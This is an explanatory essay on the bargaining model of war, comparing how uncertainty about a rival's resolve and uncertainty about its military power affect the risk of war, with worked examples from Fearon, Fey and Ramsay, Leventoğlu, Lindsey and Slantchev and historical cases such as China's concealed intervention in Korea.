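# Uncertainty about resolve and uncertainty about military power in bargaining and war

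## What separates power from resolve in the bargaining model of war

Political scientists use the bargaining model of war to explain why states fight. In the model, two governments want the same thing, often territory. They can divide it by agreement, or they can fight and let the winner take it. Their choice depends on what each expects from a war, and those expectations rest mainly on material power and resolve. Material power, also called capabilities, means the forces, weapons, plans and resources that determine a side's chance of winning. Resolve means the willingness to fight on rather than yield. A government usually knows more about its own power and resolve than its rival does, and much of the research on the causes of war concerns the consequences of that gap.

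A government that underrates its rival's military power also overrates its own chance of victory, but it can underrate its rival's resolve and still judge its own odds correctly. Power and resolve are easy to confuse because a strong rival and a determined one both drive a hard bargain.

### A stake worth 1

Most later work starts from the model in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states, A and B, dispute a stake worth 1, such as a strip of land. If they divide it, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, fighting costs A c_A and B c_B, measured on the same scale as the stake.

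War is then worth p − c_A to A, which is A's chance of winning the whole stake less its cost of fighting. To B it is worth 1 − p − c_B. Each value is also that side's minimum acceptable share of the stake, because the side would fight rather than take less. So A prefers a deal to war if x is greater than p − c_A, and B prefers a deal if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, which means x is less than p + c_B. Any division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B therefore leaves both sides better off than a war would. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it always exists because war always costs something.

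Suppose p = 0.6 and war costs A 0.1 and B 0.15. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. A will accept any share above 0.5, and B will let A have up to 0.75, so both prefer any division in that range to war. The range is 0.25 of the stake wide, which equals the two sides' combined costs of war.

This is why war is a puzzle. A's expected gain from attacking is not enough to explain war, because a deal could leave both sides better off. Suppose A holds 0.3 of the land at the start and war is worth 0.5 to it. If B handed over enough land to bring A's share to 0.6, both would do better than by fighting. An explanation of war has to show what stopped them from finding that deal or keeping to it.

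Fearon's result requires three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must like a certain half of the stake at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. And the stake must be divisible. Fearon pointed out that states can pay each other or trade one issue against another, which helps with the third assumption, the one that looks weakest because some stakes, such as a throne, cannot be shared. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, for example, and Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate building contracts.

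### Fearon's two answers

One explanation for war is private information, meaning what one side knows about itself and the other does not, together with a motive to misrepresent it. Ignorance alone would not be enough, because B could tell A whatever A didn't know about it, and both could avoid a war. But B also wants a good deal, and a weak or half-hearted B gains by passing for a strong or determined one. A knows this, so it has little reason to believe what B says. B sometimes prefers to hide its strength instead, because an enemy who knows its war plan can counter it.

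The other answer is that two sides may know everything about each other and still be unable to commit to a deal, since no authority stands above states to enforce one. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The same thing can happen in the model if striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first and only 0.45 when B does, with costs as before. A now needs at least 0.65 to hold back (0.75 less 0.1), and B will hold back only if A's share is no more than 0.60 (0.45 plus 0.15). Deals that both sides prefer to war still exist, but under any of them at least one side would do better by attacking first.

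A shift in power over time creates a similar problem. A rising state cannot commit today to making no greater demands once it is stronger, so its declining rival may attack now. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears a future attack less than the peace it would have to accept later.

Fearon allowed that an indivisible stake might logically count as a third explanation for war, though he found it less compelling. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that it is a commitment problem. Even when the stake is indivisible, both sides prefer some agreements to fighting, but neither can be held to them.

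Powell also warned against relying too heavily on private information to explain war. Of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and it is hard to believe that the fighters still had so much to learn about each other by the end. His other example is Britain before the Second World War. British leaders were unsure for much of the 1930s how much Hitler wanted, and made larger and larger concessions that they hoped would satisfy him. By the time Britain went to war, they had grown more certain about him and concluded that he wanted more than they were willing to give. Better information about an opponent can evidently lead to war as well as to peace. Private information is therefore one cause of war among others, and often only part of the explanation, but it is the cause that intelligence and forecasting might address, and the subject from here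 on.

### Where each one enters

Power enters the model through p, and resolve enters through the costs of war. The term c_B is the cost of war to B relative to how much B values the stake, so it depends on more than the soldiers and money lost.

If the land is worth V dollars to B and a war would cost B the equivalent of K dollars, war is worth (1 − p)V − K to B. Dividing by V, to bring the stake back to a value of 1, gives 1 − p − K/V, so c_B is K/V. For example, if the land is worth $10 billion to B and the war would cost it $1.5 billion, c_B is 0.15. B is more resolved, with a c_B of 0.05, if the war would cost only $0.5 billion, or if the cost stays at $1.5 billion but the land is worth $30 billion to B. In both cases B has the same minimum acceptable share and bargains identically in the model, whether it cares little about casualties or badly wants the land. Fey and Ramsay (2011),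 in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, give the same reasoning for treating uncertainty about costs as uncertainty about resolve. A state can also have a high cost of war in this sense without expecting much damage, because it sees little to gain.

A related idea, cost tolerance, is the greatest loss a side would accept before giving up the stake. In the model, B would rather fight than surrender the whole strip of land if K is less than (1 − p)V. With a 0.4 chance of winning land worth $10 billion, B would bear losses of up to $4 billion. B's cost tolerance therefore depends on its chance of winning as well as on how much it cares about the land.

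Now suppose that A has misjudged B. A believes the figures in the first row below, and one of the other rows is true.

| B's true position | p | c_B | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As A believes | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| B is secretly stronger | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 to 0.65 |
| B secretly minds losses less | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 to 0.65 |

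In both of the lower rows, B will fight if offered less than 0.35, so it rejects an offer of 0.3. The rows differ in what war is worth to A. If B is secretly stronger, war is worth only 0.4 to A, and A should have been willing to settle for less than it thought. If B secretly minds losses less, A's odds of winning are unchanged and war is still worth 0.5 to it, so A misjudged only how little B would accept.

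Hidden strength gives interdependent values, meaning that a fact only one side knows changes what war is worth to the other side too. Hidden resolve, in this model, gives independent values. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, explain how this difference affects a government's reasoning. If only B's costs are hidden, A needs to know how likely B is to fight, but not which types of B (possible versions of its opponent) would fight. If B's strength is hidden, A also needs to know which types would fight, because strong opponents are the most likely to reject a fair offer. If B rejects one, A has to consider that its own chance of winning is probably lower than it had supposed. When A knows B's strength but not its resolve, a rejection doesn't change A's estimate of its chance of winning.

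Hidden strength can also produce mutual optimism, in which each side expects to do better in war than the other side thinks it will. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7. A then wants at least 0.5 and B at least 0.55, which add up to more than the whole stake, so no division looks better than war to both. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree in this way about their relative strength. Fearon replied that war does not require such a disagreement. Two states can agree about p and still fight if one is unsure of the other's costs, because that state then faces a risk-return trade-off. A smaller offer lets it keep more if the other side accepts, but makes refusal more likely.

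Fey and Ramsay give a historical example of each kind of uncertainty. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. In the 1930s, the British Foreign Office had a fairly good picture of German armaments but was unsure how far Hitler would go for territory. The second example uses "resolve" broadly, since the British were at least as unsure about how much Hitler wanted as about how much loss he would tolerate.

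### Where the line blurs

Fearon models war as a single lottery in which both sides bear a fixed cost and neither decides partway through whether to keep fighting. In most real wars, at least one side does make that decision, which makes p and c less clearly separate.

Willingness to suffer can change who wins. A side that will bear heavy losses can prolong a war until its opponent tires of it, or until its own factories and allies begin to make a difference. This overlap between resolve and power appears in Fearon's article. He lists the population's willingness to prosecute a long war, along with military capabilities and strategy, among the private facts that might give two states different estimates of victory. One of his examples of miscalculated willingness to fight is the common account of Japan in 1941, whose leaders misjudged how long a war the United States would fight in the Pacific.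 That mistake about resolve was also a mistake about Japan's chance of winning, because its odds were very different in a short war and a long one.

Older writers did not try to separate power from resolve. Clausewitz, as Ollivant (2019) notes in *On Will and War*, counted will as a key component of an enemy's power of resistance. Some modern support comes from *Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney and colleagues 2018), which added factors for will to simulated combat and found that the outcomes always changed, in some cases significantly. These results reflect only what the simulation's designers believed about will, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect. But they do show that leaving will out of a military model, as most modelers do, is also an assumption.

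A state's expectation of victory also affects how much loss it will accept. In the example above, B would bear losses of up to $4 billion for a 0.4 chance at land worth $10 billion. If B comes to believe that its chance is 0.6, it would bear up to $6 billion, although it values the land and its soldiers no differently. An outsider who saw B accept heavier casualties might conclude that its resolve had increased, when only its expectation of victory had changed. RAND, an American research organisation, similarly treats a government's remaining weapons and troops as part of its decision whether to stop fighting, although it thinks that political and economic variables often determine the decision.

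The distinction between power and resolve holds to the extent that fighting between armies decides the war before either side loses the will to continue. In that case, B's hidden resolve doesn't affect A's odds of winning. In a contest of endurance, A's odds depend on how much loss B will tolerate, so values are interdependent even though B's private information is about resolve. Independent values are therefore a poor assumption for Afghanistan or Vietnam, but may be a good one for a quick war over a border province.

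### Three senses of resolve

Writers use "resolve" to mean different things. Some treat it as a lasting trait that some leaders or nations have and others lack, whatever the dispute is about. If they are right, past conduct should be a good guide to future conduct.

Others treat resolve as a product of the stakes, which is the natural reading of c_B as K/V. On this view, the same government may refuse to give up its capital city but be indifferent about a distant island, so an analyst would learn more by finding out how much the government values the particular stake than by studying its character.

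Kertzer (2016), in *Resolve in International Politics*, argues that neither view is enough alone. He defines resolve as steadfastness of purpose, or how firmly someone holds to an intention despite the temptation to back down, and distinguishes it from how much they wanted the thing in the first place. In his theory, resolve comes from the interaction between a situation and a person's temperament, including their patience, attitude to risk, concern for honour and self-control. This would explain why two actors can respond differently to the same situation. He also warns that accounts of resolve are often circular. People infer that the United States was less resolved than North Vietnam because it lost, then cite its weaker resolve as the reason for the loss. To tell whether resolve explained an outcome, researchers need a measure of it taken beforehand.

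In a third sense, resolve is a decision that a government makes during the conflict. McNerney, Connable and colleagues, in *National Will to Fight*, study what shapes a government's decision to continue or end its operations, and propose an exploratory model with 15 variables. A single definition can combine different senses of resolve. RAND's definition of a military unit's will to fight, which National Intelligence University's *Fight Intelligence Failures* (2024) reproduces, begins with "the disposition and decision to fight", and so includes both a trait and a choice.

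Fearon's model can treat resolve as a trait or a stake, because in either case B knows its own c_B before bargaining starts and A has to find it out. Resolve is harder to fit into the model if it is a decision that B has yet to make. Before the war, a leader may not know whether he would continue after 50,000 deaths, and in that case B has no private information about the decision for A to discover.

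## Which kind of uncertainty makes war more likely in formal models

Most formal models assume that each side knows its own strength and its own costs before it bargains, which makes it possible to compare the effects of uncertainty about resolve and uncertainty about power. They leave out the case of a government that hasn't yet decided how much loss it will bear and so has no private information about its resolve.

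When A makes a final offer, uncertainty about B's resolve can lead A to risk war where uncertainty about B's power would not. But a negotiation that never ends in war is harder to design when the uncertainty is about power, and impossible to design if war would also do little harm.

### A single offer

In the simplest procedure, Fearon's, A makes one offer and B either accepts it or fights. The following numbers are illustrative, chosen so that B's bargaining position is the same in both situations. A's average chance of winning is 0.6, and war costs it 0.1. B may be a soft type, which would accept as little as 0.10 of the stake rather than fight, or a tough type, which would accept no less than 0.35. A believes B is tough with probability 0.6.

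Only two offers make sense, and choosing between them is the risk-return trade-off. Both types accept 0.35, which leaves A with 0.65 for certain. If A offers 0.10, it keeps 0.90 when B is soft but has to fight when B is tough. An offer in between gives the soft type more than it needs and still doesn't satisfy the tough one.

Suppose first that B's toughness comes from resolve. A's chance of winning is 0.6 against either type, but war costs the soft B 0.30 and the tough B 0.05. B's chance of winning is 0.4, so war is worth 0.10 to the soft type and 0.35 to the tough type. If B refuses the low offer, A gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war. The low offer is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.66 to A on average. This is slightly more than 0.65, so A makes the low offer, and war follows 60% of the time.

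Now suppose that B's toughness comes from power. War costs either type of B 0.15, but A would beat the soft B with probability 0.75 and the tough B with probability only 0.5. A's average chance of winning is still 0.6, and B's minimum acceptable shares are still 0.10 and 0.35. But A's payoff from war after a refusal has changed. Only the tough B refuses the low offer, and war against it is now worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A. The low offer therefore gives A an average of 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.60, so A makes the safe offer and there is no war.

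| Source of B's toughness | A's result if B accepts 0.10 | A's result if B refuses 0.10 | Average from the low offer | Safe offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.65 | A gambles, and war follows 60% of the time |
| Power | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | A plays safe, and there is no war |

The results differ because refusal by a strong opponent means that A's chance of winning the war is 0.5 instead of 0.6. A gains 0.25 of the stake from a low offer that succeeds, whether B's toughness comes from resolve or from power. If the offer fails and B is resolved, A ends up with 0.50 when it could have had 0.65, a loss of 0.15. If B is strong, the loss is 0.25.

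The low offer is worth less to A when B's toughness comes from power than when it comes from resolve, because the type of B that refuses is the one A has a below-average chance of defeating. This holds in any example with two types of B, provided that B's minimum shares and A's average odds of winning are the same in both cases.

Leventoğlu (2022), in *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining*, derives a cut-off for the probability that the opponent, B, is tough. The proposer, A, gambles below the cut-off and plays safe above it. If resolve is uncertain, the cut-off is the difference between B's two possible costs, divided by the sum of B's higher cost and A's cost. Here that is 0.25/0.40, or 0.625. If power is uncertain, the cut-off is the difference between A's two possible chances of winning, divided by the sum of that difference and both sides' costs. Here that is 0.25/0.50, or 0.5.

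The 0.6 in the example falls in the narrow gap between these two figures. If A thought the probability that B was tough was 0.4, it would gamble in both situations, and war would be equally likely in both. At 0.7 it would play safe in both. (A's average odds shift a little as the mix of strong and weak types changes, so the two situations match exactly only at 0.6.) The example therefore shows the direction of the difference, but not that doubt about resolve generally raises the risk of war from zero to 60%.

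### Results for every procedure

Governments in a crisis are rarely limited to one offer. They exchange proposals, send envoys, move troops and call in mediators, and nobody can write down the rules in advance. The results of bargaining models often depend on such rules, including who speaks first and when a side may attack. Fey and Ramsay (2011) therefore looked for results that hold under every procedure in which agreements are voluntary, meaning that either side can reject a settlement that is worth less to it than war, given what it has learned about the other side during the talks.

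They used the revelation principle, a result from economics that reduces all negotiations to a very simple kind. Suppose that in any given negotiation, both sides have settled on strategies that neither wants to change, and that a mediator knows those strategies. Each side privately reports its type to the mediator, who works out what would have happened if those types had negotiated and announces that outcome. Neither side gains by lying. A weak state that claimed to be strong, for example, would get the outcome it could have had by acting like a strong state in the original negotiation, which it had already decided against. So honest reports to a mediator can produce any outcome that a negotiation can.

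Fey and Ramsay demonstrate this with a simple model of a crisis. Country 1 can challenge country 2, which can give in or resist. If country 2 resists, country 1 can back down or fight. Each country's cost of war is either low or high. In one equilibrium, country 1 always challenges, country 2 resists only if its cost is low, and country 1 then fights only if its own cost is low. In the matching scheme, each country reports its cost. If both report a low cost, they go to war. If only country 2 reports a low cost, country 1 backs down, and if country 2 reports a high cost, country 2 gives in. If country 1 had a high cost but reported a low one, it would sometimes end up in a war it would rather avoid, and if it had a low cost but reported a high one, it would back down when it preferred to fight. Country 1 therefore reports honestly, and so does country 2, for similar reasons.

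The principle is most useful for showing when war cannot be ruled out. If no scheme of honest reports always keeps the peace, no sequence of offers, threats or mediation does either.

When only the costs of war are uncertain, an arbitrator can secure peace by proposing to divide the stake according to each side's known chance of winning, which in the example gives 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. War would give each side the same share on average, minus some cost, so each side prefers the proposal to fighting, whatever its costs. The arbitrator therefore doesn't need to know how resolved either side is. This is Fey and Ramsay's Proposition 2.

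The drawback is that greater resolve then gets B no larger share. If a procedure never led to war but gave the tough B more on average than the soft one, the soft B could imitate the tough one at no risk, so both types must expect the same share. If each side's cost of war might be as low as zero, that share must exactly equal the known odds of winning (Proposition 3). In the example, war costs even the tough B 0.05 and costs A 0.1, so any fixed share for B from 0.35 to 0.50 would keep the peace.

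There is some probability of war whenever more resolved types expect to do better than less resolved ones (Corollary 1). Fey and Ramsay also show that, under any procedure, a state with a lower cost of war is at least as likely to fight as one with a higher cost, and expects to do at least as well overall.

### When war is cheap

When the uncertainty is about power, weak types of B can also imitate strong ones, so a procedure that never leads to war must again give every type of B the same share on average. But A and B no longer agree on the odds of victory, so they can't use those odds to divide the stake, and the share must be large enough that even the strongest B prefers it to war. A will concede that much only if the costs of war are high enough.

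Suppose that war costs A only 0.02 and B only 0.05, with the same chances of winning as before. The strong B has an even chance of victory and needs at least 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 of the stake. A has an average chance of 0.6 and needs at least 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.58. Together they need 1.03, more than the whole stake.

A holds out for 0.58, although war against a strong B would bring it only 0.48, because it cannot tell whether B is strong or weak. If A knew that B was strong, the two could settle, since 0.48 for A and 0.45 for B add up to less than the whole stake. If A knew that B was weak, it would expect 0.73 from war and leave B no more than 0.27, so a weak B would pretend to be strong. A procedure that never ends in war cannot deter this pretence, so it has to give both types the same terms, and A cannot infer B's type from them. A therefore has to compare those terms with the 0.58 it would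 expect from war against an average opponent.

Fey and Ramsay's Proposition 5 states the general condition. No procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace if the two sides' total costs of war are less than the difference between two probabilities. The first is A's chance of winning when A is as strong as it could be, averaged over B's possible types. The second is A's chance of winning when B is as strong as it could be, averaged over A's possible types. If total costs are at least as large as this difference, some procedure can guarantee peace, by Proposition 6. In the example, only B's strength is hidden, so the threshold is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The original costs of 0.1 and 0.15 total 0.25, well above the threshold, and the reduced costs of 0.02 and 0.05 total 0.07, below it.

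Liu (2021) restates this condition in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*: peace is possible only if the stake is large enough to satisfy the strongest type on each side at once. Liu also allows for leaders who don't bear the same costs of war as their citizens. A leader who escapes most of the suffering expects more from war and is harder to satisfy, so peace may become impossible even if the armies haven't changed.

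An outside power could make up the shortfall. In the low-cost war above, a payment worth 0.03 of the stake would be enough to give both A and the strong B what they need. But Fey and Ramsay warn that when war costs little and the possible strengths vary widely, the necessary payment can approach the value of the entire stake.

Uncertain resolve has no such threshold, because the cost of war can't be negative. If both sides know that A would win with probability 0.6, then A expects no more than 0.6 of the stake from fighting, and even a B that doesn't mind losses at all expects no more than 0.4. Giving A 0.6 and B 0.4 would therefore always satisfy both. When B's strength is hidden, no shared estimate of the odds limits what B expects from fighting. The strong B in the low-cost war wants 0.45, which is more than a B with a known 0.4 chance of winning could demand.

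### Who sets the terms

Fey and Ramsay concluded that uncertainty about costs may be relatively benign, while uncertainty about strength makes peace much harder to guarantee. In the one-offer example, however, A risked war when it was uncertain about resolve and made a safe offer when it was uncertain about power. Both findings are correct, because the example shows what a particular bargainer does when it can choose for itself, while Fey and Ramsay's results concern what any procedure could guarantee.

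An arbitrator who proposed 0.6 and 0.4 would have kept the peace in the resolve example, but A would have received 0.60, when its ultimatum was worth 0.66. A government in a position to issue the ultimatum has no reason to call the arbitrator. Leventoğlu makes this argument with a pie of 20, which the sides have an even chance of winning. War costs A 2 and costs B either 1 or 5, with equal probability. A split at the odds gives each side 10. If A instead demands 14 and offers 6, the high-cost B accepts and the low-cost B fights, which leaves A with an average of 11. (A could do better still by offering 5, for an average of 11.5, and that also beats the 11 it would get by offering 9, the least that the low-cost B would take.)

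A side that is unsure about power does not always make a safe offer, meaning one the other side is certain to accept. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, used a model with a single offer in which only the side receiving it knows the odds of winning. Fey and Ramsay studied the case where the unknown odds are spread evenly over a range. They found that a peaceful procedure exists if the total costs of war are at least half the width of the range, but that a side making a single offer will choose a safe one only if total costs are at least the full width.

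For example, suppose that A's chance of winning could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8 and that war costs A 0.1 and B 0.15. The total cost of 0.25 is more than half the width of that range (0.2), so an arbitrator could keep the peace. But it is less than the full width (0.4), so without an arbitrator A does best by making an offer that risks war. A's best offer gives B 0.30, which B refuses whenever A's true chance is below 0.55, so war occurs 37.5% of the time. With many possible strengths, A can make an offer that all but the strongest opponents accept, and the remaining risk of war is often worth taking.

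Reed argued that this kind of uncertainty is greatest when the two sides are nearly equal in power. This is plausible, because a state with almost no chance of winning can't be hiding much that would change the odds. If the range of possible odds widens near parity, the costs of war must be higher to keep the peace.

Lower costs of war also make fighting more likely in this model, and can lead to war even when neither side is very confident of winning. Wittman (2009), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of War*, studied a model in which both sides have private but incomplete information about how a war would turn out. He found that they may fight even when they are jointly pessimistic, meaning that their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 1. This can happen even if only B has private information. Suppose A's chance of winning is still between 0.4 and 0.8, but war costs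 each side 0.05. A's best offer to B is now 0.25, which carries some risk of war because only a relatively weak B would accept it. If A's true chance is 0.65, B knows this and puts its own chance at 0.35, while A puts its own at 0.6. Their estimates add up to 0.95, but B still refuses the offer because war is worth 0.30 to it.

In all these examples, the side that receives the offer has the private information. The comparison has a different result if the side that makes the offer has it. Suppose that A makes the offer, B's cost of war is common knowledge, and only A knows A's own cost. There is no war, because A can offer B what war is worth to B, and A's cost does not affect whether B accepts. The published version of Leventoğlu's paper, *Bargaining power in crisis bargaining* (2023), treats this case as trivial.

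If A's secret is its military strength, B cares about it because it affects B's chance of winning. A strong A wants to make a low offer, but a weak A would like to make the same one. In Leventoğlu's solution, a strong A can distinguish itself by making a low offer that carries a greater risk of war than a weak A would accept. If A's two possible chances of winning differ by 0.25 and the total costs of war are 0.25, as in the first example, B has to refuse the low offer half the time. If B thinks there is a 40% chance that A is strong, the overall probability of war is 20%. If B thinks the chance is at least 50%, a strong A does better by making the same moderate offer as a weak A, and B accepts.

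When the proposer has the private information, uncertainty about power can cause war but uncertainty about resolve can't, which is the reverse of the one-offer example. War is still less likely in this case when the proposer, rather than the other side, knows the truth about power. If only B knew whether it was strong when A made its offer, and B was strong with probability 0.4, the probability of war would be 40%.

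### Counteroffers

In real negotiations, the side that receives an offer can also make a counteroffer instead of accepting or attacking. In 1911, after sending the gunboat *Panther* to Morocco, Germany asked for all of the French Congo in return for accepting a French protectorate in Morocco. The two governments exchanged proposals, and Germany settled for much less without a war. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, cite this case against models in which an inadequate first offer leads straight to fighting.

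An earlier model by Powell had allowed counteroffers, but the dissatisfied state never made one. Leventoğlu and Tarar traced this to Powell's assumption that a state could go to war only in a round when the other side had made the offer. The dissatisfied state therefore could not threaten immediate war when it made its own proposal, so the other side could hold out for good terms. By waiting, the dissatisfied state could get at most the value of a war fought one round later, so it was better off attacking at once.

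They changed the rules so that either side could attack in any round. Suppose, using the figures from the resolve example, that B currently holds 0.05 of the stake and that war is worth 0.35 to the tough B. If the tough B makes a counteroffer backed by a credible threat, it might get as much as 0.50, because that leaves A with exactly what war is worth to A. Waiting to make that counteroffer means holding 0.05 for one more round, so the tough B prefers to wait if it values the next round at least two thirds as much as the present one. If it values each round at 70% of the one before, and A is at least as patient, there is an equilibrium in which A opens with 0.365 and both types accept. A lower offer would bring a counteroffer and a worse deal for A, so A has no reason to make one.

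The same rules also allow equilibria in which A makes a low offer and the tough B fights, and these exist however patient B is. Leventoğlu and Tarar consider them less plausible when B is patient, because they require the tough B to expect no gain from talking for another round. This is a judgement about which expectations the two sides would form, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics. If B is impatient, only these risky equilibria remain. A leader could be impatient in this sense if they may soon lose office, their rival is mobilising, or their messages take weeks to arrive.

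Their model includes uncertainty about costs but not about power, so it can't show which makes war more likely. It does show that the gamble over resolve depends heavily on A's ability to make its offer final. This is consistent with Fey and Ramsay's finding that a peaceful procedure is always possible when the only uncertainty is about resolve.

### Assumptions behind the comparison

Fey and Ramsay assume that the two sides' types are independent, so A can't infer anything about B's strength from its own. This is doubtful when the same facts affect both, as when two armies train with similar weapons or each has tested the other's defences. If A can partly infer B's strength from its private information, a mediator might compare the two sides' reports and give worse terms when they don't match. This penalty could discourage bluffing, but it would have to be mild because either side can walk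 away and fight. The threshold result doesn't cover this case, so peace may be easier to secure than the result implies.

These models also assume a common prior, which means both sides start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is. But governments may disagree about the value of a new weapon or the quality of an army even when neither is concealing anything. An arbitrator who wants to divide the stake according to each side's chance of winning then has to choose whose estimate to use, and one side or both may prefer war to the result.

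The peaceful division also requires a stake that can be divided. For a throne, the nearest equivalent is a lottery at the known odds, but this has the commitment problem that Powell pointed out. The loser of the draw would get nothing by accepting the result, while war would still be worth at least 0.10 to B and 0.5 to A, so the agreement wouldn't be voluntary in Fey and Ramsay's sense.

Treating war as a single lottery is the less serious assumption, since Fey and Ramsay report that their main results hold even if fighting can stop partway and negotiations resume. The assumption of known odds is more serious, because it fails in a contest of endurance, where B's resolve affects A's chance of winning. Suppose that a B that tires easily would lose with probability 0.75, a B that endures would lose with probability 0.5, and war costs either type 0.15 relative to the stake. B's secret is its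 willingness to suffer, but the calculations are the same as for hidden power. The low offer is worth 0.60 to A and the safe offer 0.65, so A should make the safe one. If A instead assumes that its odds are 0.6 whatever B's resolve, it will value the low offer at 0.66 and make it, risking a war it would have avoided had it understood how B's endurance affects the outcome.

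## Why rivals do not simply reveal their strength and resolve

In the models so far, B can make claims about itself but can never prove them, although real soldiers and governments can sometimes prove how strong they are. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) gives an example from the American Civil War. In 1862, a Confederate army surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. Its commander, John Wilder, had already refused several demands to surrender. He had no reason to believe what the Confederates told him about their numbers, so he asked to see for himself. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without another battle.

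Lindsey also cites Bismarck, who in 1887 showed the Russian ambassador Germany's secret treaty with Austria during difficult negotiations. At the siege of Fort Niagara in 1759, the British let the French commander talk to captured officers from the force that had failed to relieve him.

Resolve is harder to prove than military power. A visitor can count guns but cannot observe how many deaths a government would accept. The government could show the visitor private orders or minutes of meetings, but it might have written them for that purpose, and it could change its mind the next day. Its rivals therefore have to infer its resolve from what it does.

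### The military value of a secret

A government that could prove its strength may still prefer not to, because the proof could help its enemy fight. In Lindsey's model, A must choose which of two kinds of attack to prepare for, and only B knows how effective one of them would be.

Suppose B would win with probability 0.5 if A guarded the right front and 0.8 if A guarded the wrong one, and that fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. If B reveals its plan, A will guard the right front, and war will be worth 0.4 to each side. Lindsey assumes that they then split the gains from avoiding war equally, which gives each side half the stake. If B keeps its plan secret and A guards the wrong front, war is worth 0.7 to B. So B would rather fight than reveal its plan if it sees more than a one-in-three chance of surprising A. A could try to prevent this with a larger offer, but Lindsey finds that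 A's willingness to concede doesn't always rise quickly enough.

A weak B also benefits from secrecy. In 1943, the Allies considered Sicily their only reasonable target in the Mediterranean and expected the Germans to know it. So they staged an elaborate deception to suggest that a large army was about to attack Greece, and Germany moved some of its forces away from Sicily. The Allies were already at war, so this example shows the military value of deception but not that secrecy can start a war.

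In Lindsey's model, war can result from overestimating an opponent as well as underestimating one. If A prepares for an attack that B can't make, A has less left to defend against the attacks B can make, and B may then prefer to fight. Both strong and weak types of B sometimes fight, so A can't conclude that B is strong just because B is willing to fight.

B may also gain very little by offering proof. In the earlier one-offer example, a tough B that proved its toughness would get an offer of 0.35, exactly what war is worth to it. A soft B would get 0.10 if A could identify it, but might get 0.35 if A were uncertain. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a similar relationship, in which one side would use whatever it learned about the other to leave the other no better off than with no deal. In some equilibria, a side that can disclose evidence does worse than it would if it had none.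 One danger is that its rival may treat silence as an admission of weakness.

### Feigned weakness

In late 1950, China wanted to stop American-led United Nations forces from taking over North Korea, but it hid the preparations that might have deterred them. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) uses this case to introduce a model of why a strong side might pretend to be weak. American officials had looked for signs that China was serious, such as air-raid precautions in Beijing or large troop movements across the Yalu River, and found almost none. In late November, their command in the Far East estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea, marching at night and hiding from aircraft by day, and they defeated the UN offensive that began on 24 November.

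If China had shown its army, the Americans might have stopped, but they might also have bombed it before it could fight or sent more troops of their own. China therefore needed to look strong to deter the Americans, but weak if deterrence was going to fail.

In Slantchev's model, A knows whether it is strong or weak and demands a share of the stake. If B refuses, war follows, but B can first pay for extra mobilisation, which is worth the cost only if A is strong.

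Suppose that a strong A would win a war with probability 0.9 if B has not mobilised and 0.6 if it has, while a weak A would win with probability 0.2 or 0.15. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, and mobilising reduces B's by another 0.1. B initially sees a 30% chance that A is strong, and would be indifferent about mobilising if it put that chance at 20%. In one equilibrium, a weak A always makes a low demand, and a strong A makes the same demand 58% of the time.

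| A's demand | Who makes it | Chance that B refuses | State of B's army if war follows | Average result for a strong A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | A weak A always, a strong A 58% of the time | 40% | Unprepared | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | A strong A 42% of the time | 88% | Prepared | 0.57 |

The low demand gives a strong A poor terms if B accepts, but war against an unprepared B is worth 0.85 to A. The high demand would bring better terms, but B usually refuses it, and war against a prepared B is worth only 0.55. The two demands are equally good for a strong A on average, so it sometimes makes each. A weak A avoids the high demand because it would probably have to fight a prepared enemy.

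So if A hasn't sent a costly signal, B can't safely conclude that A is weak. The Americans drew that conclusion about China. The model offers a reason why China might have hidden its strength, but the case is not a clean test of the model, and Slantchev allows that war may already have been unavoidable by November.

He also suggests that open politics could be a disadvantage in a crisis. If voters and opposition parties make it obvious that a leader is unwilling to fight, that leader can't gain by being mistaken for a resolved one. In the example, B would concede at most 0.25 to an A it knew to be weak, while a weak A can demand 0.39 when B is unsure.

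Feigned weakness explains war only when A can't prove its strength at little loss to itself. Lindsey notes that if a strong A could prove its strength at no loss, it would gain more that way than by feigning weakness. In the example, B would accept a demand of 0.75 from an A it knew to be strong, more than the average of 0.57 that A gets otherwise. In Lindsey's own model, both sides could settle after a free and convincing disclosure, but B may still choose secrecy because it expects too large an advantage from surprise.

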